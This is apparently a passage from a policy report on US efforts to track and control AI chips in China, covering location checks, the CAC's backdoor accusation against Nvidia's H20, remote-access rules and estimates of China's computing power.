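Nvidia denies that its chips contain kill switches, which implies that none of them enforced licences in 2025. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* described an earlier plan by Foster to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up, and he told MIT Technology Review that in the new year he would propose compulsory licences for operating advanced chips. Licensing might use security features that chips already have, but flexible guarantees need a new design. Major changes to a chip's architecture usually take two to three years, and the new chips would then have to replace millions of old ones.

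### Which chips in China a US rule could bind

American law can set conditions on a chip before its maker sells it, so Washington has the most influence over new American chips, but hardly any of those now enter China legally. At roughly $31,000 per chip, the price implied by the MIRI treaty's figure for a 16-chip cluster, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales there in the third quarter would amount to about 77,000 chips. China was acquiring about a million AI chips a quarter in early 2026, so a location requirement on every licensed Nvidia chip would have covered about 8 percent of that supply. Nvidia has stopped those shipments, so the share is now close to zero.

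Nvidia made 34 percent of the AI chips that IDC counted in the first half of 2026. A rule on Nvidia chips could have covered at most that share, and only if every chip had arrived after the rule took effect and kept its software. Chinese companies made at least 47 percent, or about 944,000 chips, and no US rule would have covered any of them.

| Chips | Reported number | Could a US rule put a location check on them? |
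| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese-made chips, first half of 2026 | At least 944,000 | No |
| Nvidia chips shipped in China, first half of 2026 | About 678,000 | Only if their present owners install the software |
| H200s stored in Hong Kong | About 600,000, per Crawford | Possibly, as a condition of a legal transfer to the mainland |
| Chips smuggled into China, 2024–25 | Over 450,000, per Tavenner | No, though a rule could cover the chips that smugglers target next |
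| New licensed exports to China | None since Nvidia stopped shipping | Yes |

The groups in the table overlap, so the numbers do not add up to a total. The Hong Kong figure is the least certain. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026), a personal newsletter, attributes it to Reuters, along with a report that several Chinese internet companies had each obtained roughly 10,000 H200s. At $31,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth about $19 billion, far more than Nvidia's licensed sales in the third quarter, so suppliers may still own most of the stockpile. The Chip Security Act would in principle cover the stockpile, because the committee's text applies to chips that move within a foreign country as well as to new exports, and Washington treats Hong Kong as part of China for export control purposes. A legal transfer to the mainland could therefore trigger the requirement, if Beijing let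 the chips in and Washington still allowed the sale.

Chips already in use in China are harder to reach. Timed location checks need only software on recent Nvidia models, so owners could add them at any time, but a Chinese data centre has no reason to volunteer for an American audit. Nvidia could make the software a condition of future updates. Some owners would probably accept that, while others would keep running the old version or switch to Huawei chips sooner.

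The US government has also claimed some authority over Chinese-made chips. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate US export controls, on the grounds that Huawei had probably made them with American technology. The warning may deter a Malaysian cloud company from using Ascend chips if it also wants to buy from Nvidia. But the US government cannot put a private key or a licence counter into an Ascend chip, because Huawei writes the firmware and China's government decides what Huawei must include.

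It is unclear whether any Chinese law requires comparable features or any Chinese chip maker has built them in. Beijing has less use for them against smuggling, since Huawei sells most of its AI chips at home. It could want them for other purposes, such as checking that scarce chips stay with the companies officials assigned them to. Such a tracking system would report to Beijing, so it would help an international agreement only if Beijing shared the results.

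Two parts of the defence bill are also in tension. The Chip Security Act would attach checks to exported chips, while the AI Overwatch Act would stop the most powerful of those chips from going to China. Each further restriction on sales leaves fewer American chips in Chinese data centres that could legally carry a check.

### Whether partial reach is enough

Supporters of location checks can fairly answer most of this by saying that they never meant the checks to cover Huawei. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another American think tank, who says that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after export. Every Nvidia chip that a smuggler might want starts under American jurisdiction, so a check that covers those chips covers the whole problem that export controls are supposed to solve, however many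 chips Huawei makes.

The potential gains are large too. If the 450,000 smuggled chips were about as powerful as H100s, they provided more computing power than Huawei's shipments in the first half of 2026, which amounted to at most about 343,000 H100-equivalents. Stopping even half of that smuggling would deprive Chinese developers of a lot of computing power. The checks don't have to catch every smuggler to be useful. For example, a distributor whose chips all stop responding to the checks a week after delivery would probably face questions before its next order.

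Whether this case holds up over time depends on how easily customers can switch. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier draft of the bill, opens with the aim of making American technology the foundation of AI worldwide. Transformer sets out an argument that the Act could do the opposite, because foreign buyers who distrust tracked chips could turn to Huawei. For now, Huawei cannot supply many of these buyers. Even McGuire's generous assumption gave it about 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026, and Chinese developers want all of that. The danger will grow if Chinese production does, and a check that seemed to do Nvidia little harm when it had no serious rival could then drive customers away.

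An international agreement would need to cover Chinese-made chips as well as American ones. If Huawei's shipments in the first half of 2026 were all Ascend 910C chips, they could support about 35 simultaneous 30-day training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. A treaty that tracked every Nvidia chip but no Huawei chips would restrict American laboratories while leaving Chinese ones with enough hardware to exceed its limits many times over. China might accept such a treaty, but the US Senate would not approve it.

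Timed location checks would work on Huawei's Ascend chips as well as on Nvidia's, because replies from both travel through fibre at the same speed. Huawei would have to give each chip a private key, inspectors would need the matching public keys, and China would have to allow landmark servers near its data centres. The weak point would be that the checks only cover chips on the list of keys. Huawei could leave chips off the list or build some without keys, and the United States could also leave chips off Nvidia's list. Location checks could therefore help inspectors confirm, to within about 20 miles, that declared chips had stayed where a government said they were, but inspectors would still need factory counts and searches to find undeclared chips.

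## What did China accuse Nvidia's H20 chip of, and what followed?

American proposals to track chips had consequences in China long before any became law. On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after Washington let Nvidia resume H20 sales, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned the company over "backdoor" risks in the chip.

The newsletter Geopolitechs translated the CAC's statement in *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). The CAC wrote that Nvidia's chips had serious security problems and that US lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking features. It added that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The CAC required Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting documents.

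The CAC invoked three laws, on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Each lets officials who find a significant security risk summon the company and order it to fix the problem. A summons is not a penalty, and Geopolitechs put Nvidia's likely maximum fine at 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review was a bigger threat. In 2023 the American memory maker Micron failed such a review after seven weeks, and some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove its products.

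Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely.

The CAC's statement contained no test results and identified no faulty component. *"Sophisticated" backdoors* (2025), an article on the German technology site heise, reported no known confirmation that the tracking and shutdown technology existed and said it was unclear which experts the CAC meant. Some Chinese commentators argued that a backdoor was possible. The columnist Wang Xinxi, quoted in Asia Times, reasoned that Nvidia could have hidden one in the encrypted areas of its chips. That possibility is a reason to inspect a chip, but it is not evidence of tampering.

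### Location reporting, remote shutdown and backdoors

The accusation combined three different features. Location reporting reveals where a chip is but does not stop it from working. Remote shutdown lets someone else stop the chip by sending a command or refusing to renew a licence. The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China* defines a backdoor as a hidden way around normal authentication or security controls.

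A chip can have location tracking, remote shutdown or a backdoor without having the others. A shutdown feature described in the seller's manual is not a backdoor, because the buyer knows about it. A backdoor might copy data without revealing the chip's location or shutting it down. News reports blurred these distinctions further. Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) reported that the CAC had found a backdoor in the H20 because of its built-in tracking and shutdown technologies, though the CAC had written only that such technologies were mature.

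| Feature | Who could use it | Public evidence that the H20 had it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Location reporting | Whoever receives the chip's replies | Software could probably have added it; nobody showed that H20s were reporting to anyone |
| Remote shutdown | Whoever can send the command or withhold the licence | None |
| Backdoor | Whoever knows about it | None |

The tracking claim was the most plausible. According to Asia Times, some engineers thought Nvidia's existing management software could locate its chips, each of which has a unique serial number, and Google already tracked the chips in its own data centres. But Google owned those chips and the network they ran on. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in May that finding chips after their sale was impossible.

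Nvidia published a longer denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in English and Chinese. In it, Nvidia accepted monitoring software that customers know about and control, but rejected any hardware control that could disable a chip without its owner's consent. That distinction is less clear now that Nvidia plans to make its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for overseas neoclouds.

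The difference is also hard to check, because a buyer who cannot read a chip's firmware, the built-in code that controls it, has to take the maker's word that a location feature does nothing else. Some designs, such as region locking, openly combine the functions. Beijing's suspicion of location checks therefore had some basis, though it was not evidence of a problem with the H20.

### What happened to H20 and H200 sales

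In the weeks before August 12, Chinese authorities sent notices to a range of companies advising them against buying the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The advice was strongest for government and national security work, including work by private companies.

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, also wrote that Nvidia could shut down its chips through a hardware backdoor, again without published proof. Many outlets reported that the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, had demanded "convincing security proofs" from Nvidia. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese state media, found that the newspaper had not printed this demand. One of the newspaper's commentators had posted the piece on WeChat, in a chatty style and with a video. The project's director,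 David Bandurski, read the post as an attempt to pressure Nvidia, with less authority than an editorial that speaks for the leadership.

In late August, Huang said that China had asked about backdoors and that Nvidia had made it very clear there were none, according to 德正 (2025) in Deutsche Welle. The H20 made up 80 percent of Nvidia's revenue in China, according to the same report. In July, Nvidia had ordered another 300,000 H20s, worth about $3.6 billion, from TSMC, but Beijing effectively stopped sales around August, according to TradingPedia (2026). The damage from the accusation is hard to measure because Washington had blocked the same sales from April to July.

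Beijing also restricted the H200. In January 2026, customs officials told agents that the chip could not enter China, and the government told technology companies to buy it only when necessary. In The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*, one person briefed on the matter called this "basically a ban for now", but the sources could not explain Beijing's motives. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s, according to LexisNexis.

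By May the United States had licensed about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200, but Nvidia had delivered none. TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) attributes the delay partly to Beijing's security concerns. The worry about the H20 therefore probably contributed to the delay, but it cannot have been decisive, because Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent import some H200s in August. That would have been reckless if officials had believed that Washington could switch the chips off and that this mattered for every user.

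### Why Beijing acted

There is evidence that China genuinely feared American control. On July 21, ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign makers might build backdoors into chips and control them with special signals. Two days later the White House published its AI Action Plan, telling officials to explore location features on advanced chips to keep them out of "countries of concern". Senator Cotton had already introduced the Chip Security Act. Geopolitechs considers these plans the key reason for the summons. The notices about the H20 were also strongest in the areas that would most concern a security official.

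If security was the whole explanation, though, officials should have wanted to settle the question, for example by setting a test for Nvidia to pass or publishing what they found when they took an H20 apart. Yuyuan Tantian also criticized the H20 for reasons other than security, calling it outdated and bad for the environment.

Others saw the accusation as a bargaining move. *For Nvidia* (Chen, 2025) points out that the summons came days after US-China trade talks in Stockholm. The H20 was already part of the trade negotiations. According to Asia Times, Washington had agreed to allow shipments again in return for Chinese rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. China's commerce ministry denied that it had asked for the H20 at all. Chinese officials could pursue or drop the accusation, which made it useful in such talks, but the later refusal of most H200s weakens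 this reading.

Protecting Chinese chip makers explains more of what Beijing did. Two US cabinet members, Scott Bessent and Howard Lutnick, had publicly dismissed the H20 as a "fourth-generation" chip whose sale would help hold back Huawei. Wang argued that Huawei's Ascend 910B already had more computing power than the H20, and that companies preferred the H20 only for its faster data transfer and CUDA software. Each refusal of an Nvidia chip sent some of that demand to Huawei. LexisNexis similarly describes the government's later hesitation over the H200 as an effort to balance urgent demand for chips against the growth of the domestic industry.

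Fear of sabotage and the desire to promote Huawei did not conflict, because the Ministry of State Security itself advised using domestic chips in sensitive posts. Either motive would have led officials to send companies much the same notice. The balance between them matters for any future agreement, because technical proof that a chip is harmless could satisfy an official worried about sabotage but would not persuade one promoting Huawei.

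### American warnings about Huawei's chips

On May 13, 2025, eleven weeks before the summons, the Commerce Department's export control agency, BIS, issued a warning about Huawei's Ascend chips. *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, use, finance or service an item if they know that someone broke US export rules in connection with it.

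BIS said the companies that designed and made the chips had probably used American technology without the licences they needed. It did not allege that the chips spied on their users. Users risked fines, loss of export privileges and even prison. BIS exempted people who obtained a chip solely to find out what it could do, including through destructive testing.

Peter Lichtenbaum, who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, explains in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025) that a company breaks the rule only if it knows that a violation is highly probable. By announcing its suspicion, BIS gave the whole industry that knowledge. BIS officials later told companies that even updating software that supports an Ascend chip would count as servicing it, though Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis for this unclear.

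BIS soon dropped the words "anywhere in the world" from its press release but kept the guidance. China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who helped carry out the US measures could be breaking China's law against foreign sanctions, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens ‘Legal’ Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025). A company with business in both countries could therefore face a US penalty for using Ascend chips and a Chinese penalty for refusing them.

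Malaysia may be the first government to test the guidance publicly. In September 2026 it was leaning towards the Ascend 910C for a national AI project worth about $494 million, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). It had not signed anything, and no other foreign government had openly chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones (Stan, *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*, 2026).

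The public evidence is stronger for the American accusation about Ascend than for the Chinese one about the H20, since TSMC did illicitly make large numbers of processors for Huawei. The H20 case more closely resembles the older American campaign against Huawei's telecoms equipment. In 2018, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, six US intelligence chiefs warned that Huawei could carry out "undetected espionage". The following year a British review found security flaws in Huawei's products but no sign that they gave Beijing a backdoor. An American official told the Associated Press, as carried by The Washington Times (2019), that Washington had not expected to find one, because China could get in through ordinary flaws in the code.

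### Controls that neither government could operate alone

Both governments feared what the other could do with technology after the sale. If Washington alone could locate or disable chips in Chinese data centres, Beijing would have to plan for it to do so in a crisis, whatever the control's stated purpose. American officials would think the same about a control that Beijing ran. The H20 lost its market without anyone showing that it contained such a control, so an agreement that openly put one into chips would need to address this fear convincingly.

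Chips could report their location without having any shutdown feature. A chip needs only to receive a random number and return it signed, so a data centre could route this traffic through its own gateway and block all other messages. An operator might still worry that a particular number was a secret trigger. To address this, the two governments could each supply half of the number, so that neither could choose the whole.

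The other side's engineers could also inspect the chip's design and firmware. That would expose trade secrets, and a clean design does not prove that the finished chip matches it. A Chinese commentator quoted in Asia Times, citing the chairman of the security company Qihoo 360, warned that someone could insert malicious code during manufacturing, packaging or testing. Inspectors would therefore have to pick finished chips at random and take them apart, as the BIS exemption already allows Americans to do with Ascend chips. The British review of Huawei suggests that inspection has limits. It found no backdoor, but American officials treated the ordinary flaws it found as nearly as bad.

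If an agreement included a shutdown feature, the two governments could hold the keys jointly. Neither would then have sole control, but someone could still steal the keys or find a way around them. Nvidia warns against such features, and its main historical example is the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with a system of stored keys to give the US government access. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and it made users trust the technology less.

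If joint control meant that a shutdown command needed both governments' signatures, neither could use it as a weapon, but a government that broke the agreement could protect its own chips by refusing to sign. If it meant that each chip needed a regular licence with both signatures to keep running, a violator could no longer protect its chips, but either government could stop the other's chips by withholding its signature, which is the power that the CAC objected to.

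A third keyholder would solve this problem if any two of the three signatures were enough to renew a licence. Neither government alone could then stop the other's chips, and a violator's chips would stop once the third party agreed the violator had broken the rules. Both governments would have to trust the third party with their data centres, and each would still need inspections to be sure the chipmaker had left no hidden way around the keys.

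## Can US rules see Chinese firms' computing outside China?

The controls described so far track a chip from its maker to its user. Chinese developers can get around them by renting chips abroad. For example, a laboratory in Hangzhou can train a model over the internet on Nvidia chips in Malaysia that the owner bought legally and never moved. Many Chinese developers train their systems this way.

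Chinese companies use computing power abroad in three ways. Some rent American chips from a foreign cloud company. Others own American chips and keep them in a foreign data centre. Others use the overseas data centres of a Chinese cloud company such as Alibaba, Tencent or Huawei. Those data centres may run on American chips, Chinese chips or both.

### Renting American chips

For years, US export controls did not cover renting computing power. BIS concluded in January 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network fell outside its rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS confirmed that position in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy H100 chips could therefore rent thousands of them without anyone having to tell BIS.

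In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule that would at least have required cloud providers to record who was renting their computers. It would have covered American cloud companies and the foreign firms that resell their services. Before opening an account, the provider would have had to find out whether the customer was foreign and who really owned the account, and to record names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses. The provider would also have had 15 days to report to the Commerce Department any purchase that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model with abilities useful for cyberattacks.

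The proposed AI reporting duty rested on an executive order by President Biden. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had made the rule final. Even a final rule would not have covered a Malaysian cloud company that owned its Nvidia chips and did not resell another company's service.

The AI Diffusion Rule, published the same month, would have covered that company. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, most countries would each have had an allocation of about 50,000 H100-equivalents. Data centres that wanted more would have needed approved status from BIS, which carried oversight and security conditions. A company could also have bought about 1,700 H100-equivalents without using its country's allocation. At 40 percent of peak speed, those could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 24 weeks.

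CSIS doubted that BIS could check what buyers told it. The rule relied heavily on companies to report how many chips they already had, and a company that had used up its quota could order through another that had not. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access to chips as well as their movement. The House passed it by a wide margin in January 2026, but it is not among the three chip bills that Senator Scott agreed to attach to the annual defence bill.

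### How the November 2026 rule works

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts exports and transfers of chips but does not restrict renting itself. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, China or another country under a US arms embargo. Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP).

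A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For an H100 that is about 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s.

About 300 of Nvidia's newer B200s would also reach the threshold. At 40 percent of peak speed, 750 H100s need 39 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft treaty, and nearly 13 months to perform 10²⁵. The threshold therefore catches most serious training, but a customer using fewer chips for longer could stay below it and still exceed the strictest proposed limit.

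The rule counts data centres together if their operator has linked them to share work. It also covers indirect access, such as when a middleman rents chips and sublets them to a Chinese laboratory. A data centre that buys chips for local customers needs a licence when it later rents more than the threshold to Chinese ones. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) makes exporters and data centres responsible for finding out who their customers are, including who owns them indirectly.

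These provisions make the rule a kind of know-your-customer rule, but BIS relies on the applications it receives for information. A foreign cloud company that rents 700 H100s to a Chinese laboratory has to check its customer but does not have to apply to BIS. If the laboratory rents another 700 from a competitor, each company sees only the 700 it rents out.

The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, runs one of the largest. The exemption is hard to police because the same chips can run recommender systems and train language models, so a cloud company would have to know both who its customer was and what the customer was running.

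Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence. Those that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to a company that plans to buy more Nvidia chips but a weak one to a company ready to switch to Huawei. The rule doesn't seem to cover chips that stay in the United States, since it controls exports and transfers abroad. Washington could demand an American cloud company's records in an investigation, but the 2024 proposal that would have required such companies to report foreign customers' training runs was dropped.

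Two weeks before the rule, Nvidia had reportedly set its own limit. Its sales staff verbally told cloud companies that under new contracts they must sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese companies, according to five people who spoke to the *Financial Times* (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied this.

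A percentage is a poor limit on computing power because the amount it allows grows with the company's size. Without a licence, a cloud company with 100,000 H100s could sell Chinese customers the use of 49,000, 65 times the government's threshold, while one with 1,500 could sell the use of 735. Any figures would also go to Nvidia instead of BIS, and auditors would have little to check because the requirement is unwritten.

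### Owning American chips abroad

Chinese companies have for some time needed a licence to buy American chips for data centres in any foreign country. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) describes BIS guidance confirming that this requirement still applied after the AI Diffusion Rule ended. The requirement depends on where the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. This test works when the buyer discloses its ownership, but a front company will conceal it. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, of helping Nvidia chips reach China.

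The H200 exports that Washington approved in 2026 came with the most explicit know-your-customer duty now in force. Under the licensing rule in the Federal Register (2026), the company receiving the chips must screen remote users and keep out unauthorised ones. The company applying for the licence must give BIS a list of remote users that are based, or have a parent company, in China or seven other countries. BIS therefore gets the names before the chips ship, whereas the 2024 proposal would have triggered a report only after a customer made a suspicious purchase.

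Some of those H200s may never enter China. James reports that each approved company was understood to be allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. This fits with Beijing's reluctance to approve imports, because Chinese companies get the computing power they need while data centres at home keep buying Chinese chips. If a company kept 50,000 H200s in Southeast Asia, they could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about six days.

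This is the best arrangement Washington has had for seeing Chinese firms' computing abroad. The chips are American, the owner has applied for a licence under its own name, and inspectors need permission from a third government rather than from Beijing. But Nvidia has stopped shipping the chips, so it is uncertain how many will end up abroad on these terms.

Slashdot's *Nvidia Stopped Disclosing Singapore Sales As Revenues Hit $104 Billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia now sorts its revenue by the location of customers' headquarters instead of their billing addresses. This could in principle show purchases by Chinese companies more accurately, because a Chinese firm's Singapore subsidiary would count as Chinese. But the public can no longer see how much business is billed through Singapore, which smuggling investigators would like to know.

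### Chinese clouds' overseas regions

In 2025 Alibaba Cloud advertised 29 regions worldwide, about half of them outside mainland China. Huawei Cloud advertised more than 30 and Tencent Cloud about 20, also counting those on the mainland. These totals are a poor measure of AI computing capacity, since a region can have thousands of AI chips or none.

If an overseas region runs on Nvidia chips, its Chinese owner needed a licence to buy them, and the same problems with front companies arise. If it runs on Huawei's Ascend chips, the US government has almost no information about it. No American company sold the chips or keeps records of their use, and BIS's warning that using Ascend chips could break US rules does not require anyone to report anything. An American landlord or network company might notice that a tenant was using a lot of electricity, but it would not know whom the computing was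 for. American officials can, however, demand records from regions in the United States, where Alibaba has had two, in Virginia and Silicon Valley.

| Arrangement | What Washington can learn through American firms | What it can learn through the chip's origin | What stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese firm rents from an American cloud company abroad | Customer and billing records | A licence application above about 750 H100s | What the customer computes |
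| Chinese firm rents American chips from a foreign cloud company | Nvidia's sales to the cloud company | A licence application above about 750 H100s | Smaller rentals, front companies |
| Chinese firm owns American chips abroad | Nvidia's sales records | A licence application; for H200s, a list of remote users | Front companies, chips resold after delivery |
| Chinese cloud region with American chips | Nvidia's sales records | A licence application from the cloud company | Front companies, most customers |
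| Chinese cloud region with Chinese chips | Almost nothing | Nothing | Nearly everything |

### Losing sight of customers and denying them chips

The November rule gives Chinese developers a reason to move down that table. When a Chinese laboratory rents from a Malaysian cloud company, its contracts, payments and network logs are held by people who do not answer to Beijing and usually want to stay on good terms with Washington. If the laboratory moves to Ascend chips in China, companies that answer to Beijing hold all of those records.

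There are early signs of such a move. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). It also expects that Chinese laboratories may train their models at home and run the finished ones abroad. This account is second-hand and dates from the first weeks of the rule, and some of the delayed business may resume once licences arrive. If the prediction is right, training, which most proposed agreements would limit, would move to China. The work left abroad would be running finished models, which is easier to divide among small sites below the threshold.

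Supporters of the rule reply that BIS intended it to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips, not to make their computing visible. Companies that leave Nvidia data centres have to replace the chips they were renting. A laboratory that gives up 10,000 rented H100s would need about 16,700 Ascend 910Cs to get the same performance. That is 3 percent of what Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026, so one favoured laboratory could get enough, but the whole industry could not because Huawei's customers already want more chips than it can make.

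The rule's critics also tend to overstate how much Washington could see before. Cloud companies had records of their Chinese customers but didn't have to send them to BIS. The main thing the United States gave up in November was the chance to build a reporting system around those customers while they still depended on American chips.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will decide licence applications case by case, so it could approve a data centre on condition that the operator reports how many chips each Chinese customer uses. Each such approval would give BIS information about Chinese firms' computing, but it would also give those firms more computing power. The case for refusing is strongest now, while Chinese chips are scarce. Reporting conditions will also become less effective as Chinese chips improve, because they bind only customers who still want American chips.

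### What host governments could report

A host government has authority over data centres on its territory that Washington lacks. Malaysia, for example, can inspect any data centre in the country, whether its chips came from Nvidia or Huawei, and Malaysian agencies already handle building permits, customs declarations, company registrations and power connections. Malaysia could require each operator with more than, say, 750 H100-equivalents to report the number and type of its chips, who owns them, and any customer renting a large share of them.

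Customer reports would matter because a site with 750 H100s is easy to miss. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container, so 750 would fit in eight containers. The site would draw roughly a megawatt, as much as many ordinary factories.

Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export or tranship high-performance American AI chips. This helps against smuggling but does not record who rents the chips that stay in the country. Singapore may be closer to doing so. Compute Forecast's *Singapore’s AI Data Center Standard* (2026) argues that the country's licensing of AI data centres could be a template for computing permits elsewhere. Such licences would be a natural place to add a reporting requirement.

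In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, subject to security requirements and reporting directly to Washington. Those conditions cover the American chips the two companies buy, but they would not cover an Alibaba cloud region in Dubai that ran on Chinese chips.

Washington has also given host governments a reason to cooperate. The November rule added a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Stan (2026) notes in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the government receives monthly reports. The Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions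 or tighter export rules.

Such threats can also discourage disclosure. A government that reports a large Chinese customer in one of its data centres may lose the business and be asked why it took so long. Malaysia is also considering Ascend chips for its national AI project, so it has little wish to inspect data centres on behalf of the United States. Beijing could object too, since it has warned that companies helping to carry out American measures may be breaking Chinese law.

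Host governments would find reporting easier to defend if they treated both sides alike. Malaysia could send the same totals to Washington and Beijing, or to an international body, and include the computing that American companies rent in Malaysia. Washington would have to accept Beijing learning something about American companies' capacity abroad, and both would have to trust the Malaysian inspectors. The reports would not cover data centres inside the US or China, but they would count Nvidia and Ascend chips in the same way.

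## How well can outsiders count China's chips and training runs?

Host governments can count the chips that Chinese companies use abroad, but roughly two-thirds of the computing power available to Chinese developers is in China itself. Outsiders estimate the computing power in China from sellers' accounts, factory capacity, satellite images, companies' announcements and intelligence. Their published totals are probably right to within a factor of three. Training runs are harder to count, because a developer can do one with chips it already has, and outsiders usually learn its size only if the developer publishes it.

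### Sellers' accounts

Most public counts of AI chips use data from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps open databases of chips and data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten take a world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips from this data. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and about 3.4 million to smaller or unknown owners.

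These "chips" must be H100-equivalents, though Koopmanschap and Barten don't say so. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) estimates that Chinese companies bought nearly 1.5 million H20s alone, more than the 1.12 million "chips" given for the whole country. Those H20s are equivalent to only 224,000 H100s.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists American owners such as Google and Microsoft by name, but puts all Chinese buyers into one category and leaves out smuggled chips. ChinaTalk includes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use abroad.

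| Source of computing power | Best estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range | High end ÷ low end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 1.4 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 2 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million | 7 |
| Chips used remotely abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 3 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 2.7 |

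The estimate for legal purchases has the narrowest range because Nvidia and AMD publish their accounts, and nearly every H800 and H20 that Nvidia sold went to China. It is weakest for the older A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide, so ChinaTalk had to guess China's share.

A second ChinaTalk writer instead estimated how much computing China's models would need, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, using newer data from customs records and Chinese production, estimates that about 10 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, compared with 72 percent in the United States. ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China is about 9 percent of its world total of 20 million. The agreement is reassuring, but the two estimates are not fully independent because ChinaTalk took many of its chip counts from Epoch AI.

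A reader's comment under the ChinaTalk article cites an official figure from a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, which put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 × 10²¹ operations per second at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's number, if the figure is for 16-bit operations, or half as many if it is for 8-bit operations.

Sellers' accounts do not show which chips smugglers took, so Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number in two ways. One adds up the chips in indictments and news investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scales up the total to account for undetected smuggling. The other multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each handles. The combined estimate is 466,000 chips, close to the 450,000 that Tavenner cites. Because many were Nvidia's newer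 B200s, they amount to about 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Much of that range comes from a guess about how much smuggling is detected. The researchers think about a quarter is, but allow for anything from 10 to 80 percent, and the first estimate is eight times as large at 10 percent as at 80 percent.

Comparing two parties' records of the same goods can reveal discrepancies. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that US officials suspect, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Huawei chips that stay in China cross no border, so foreigners have no second record to compare.

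### Factory capacity

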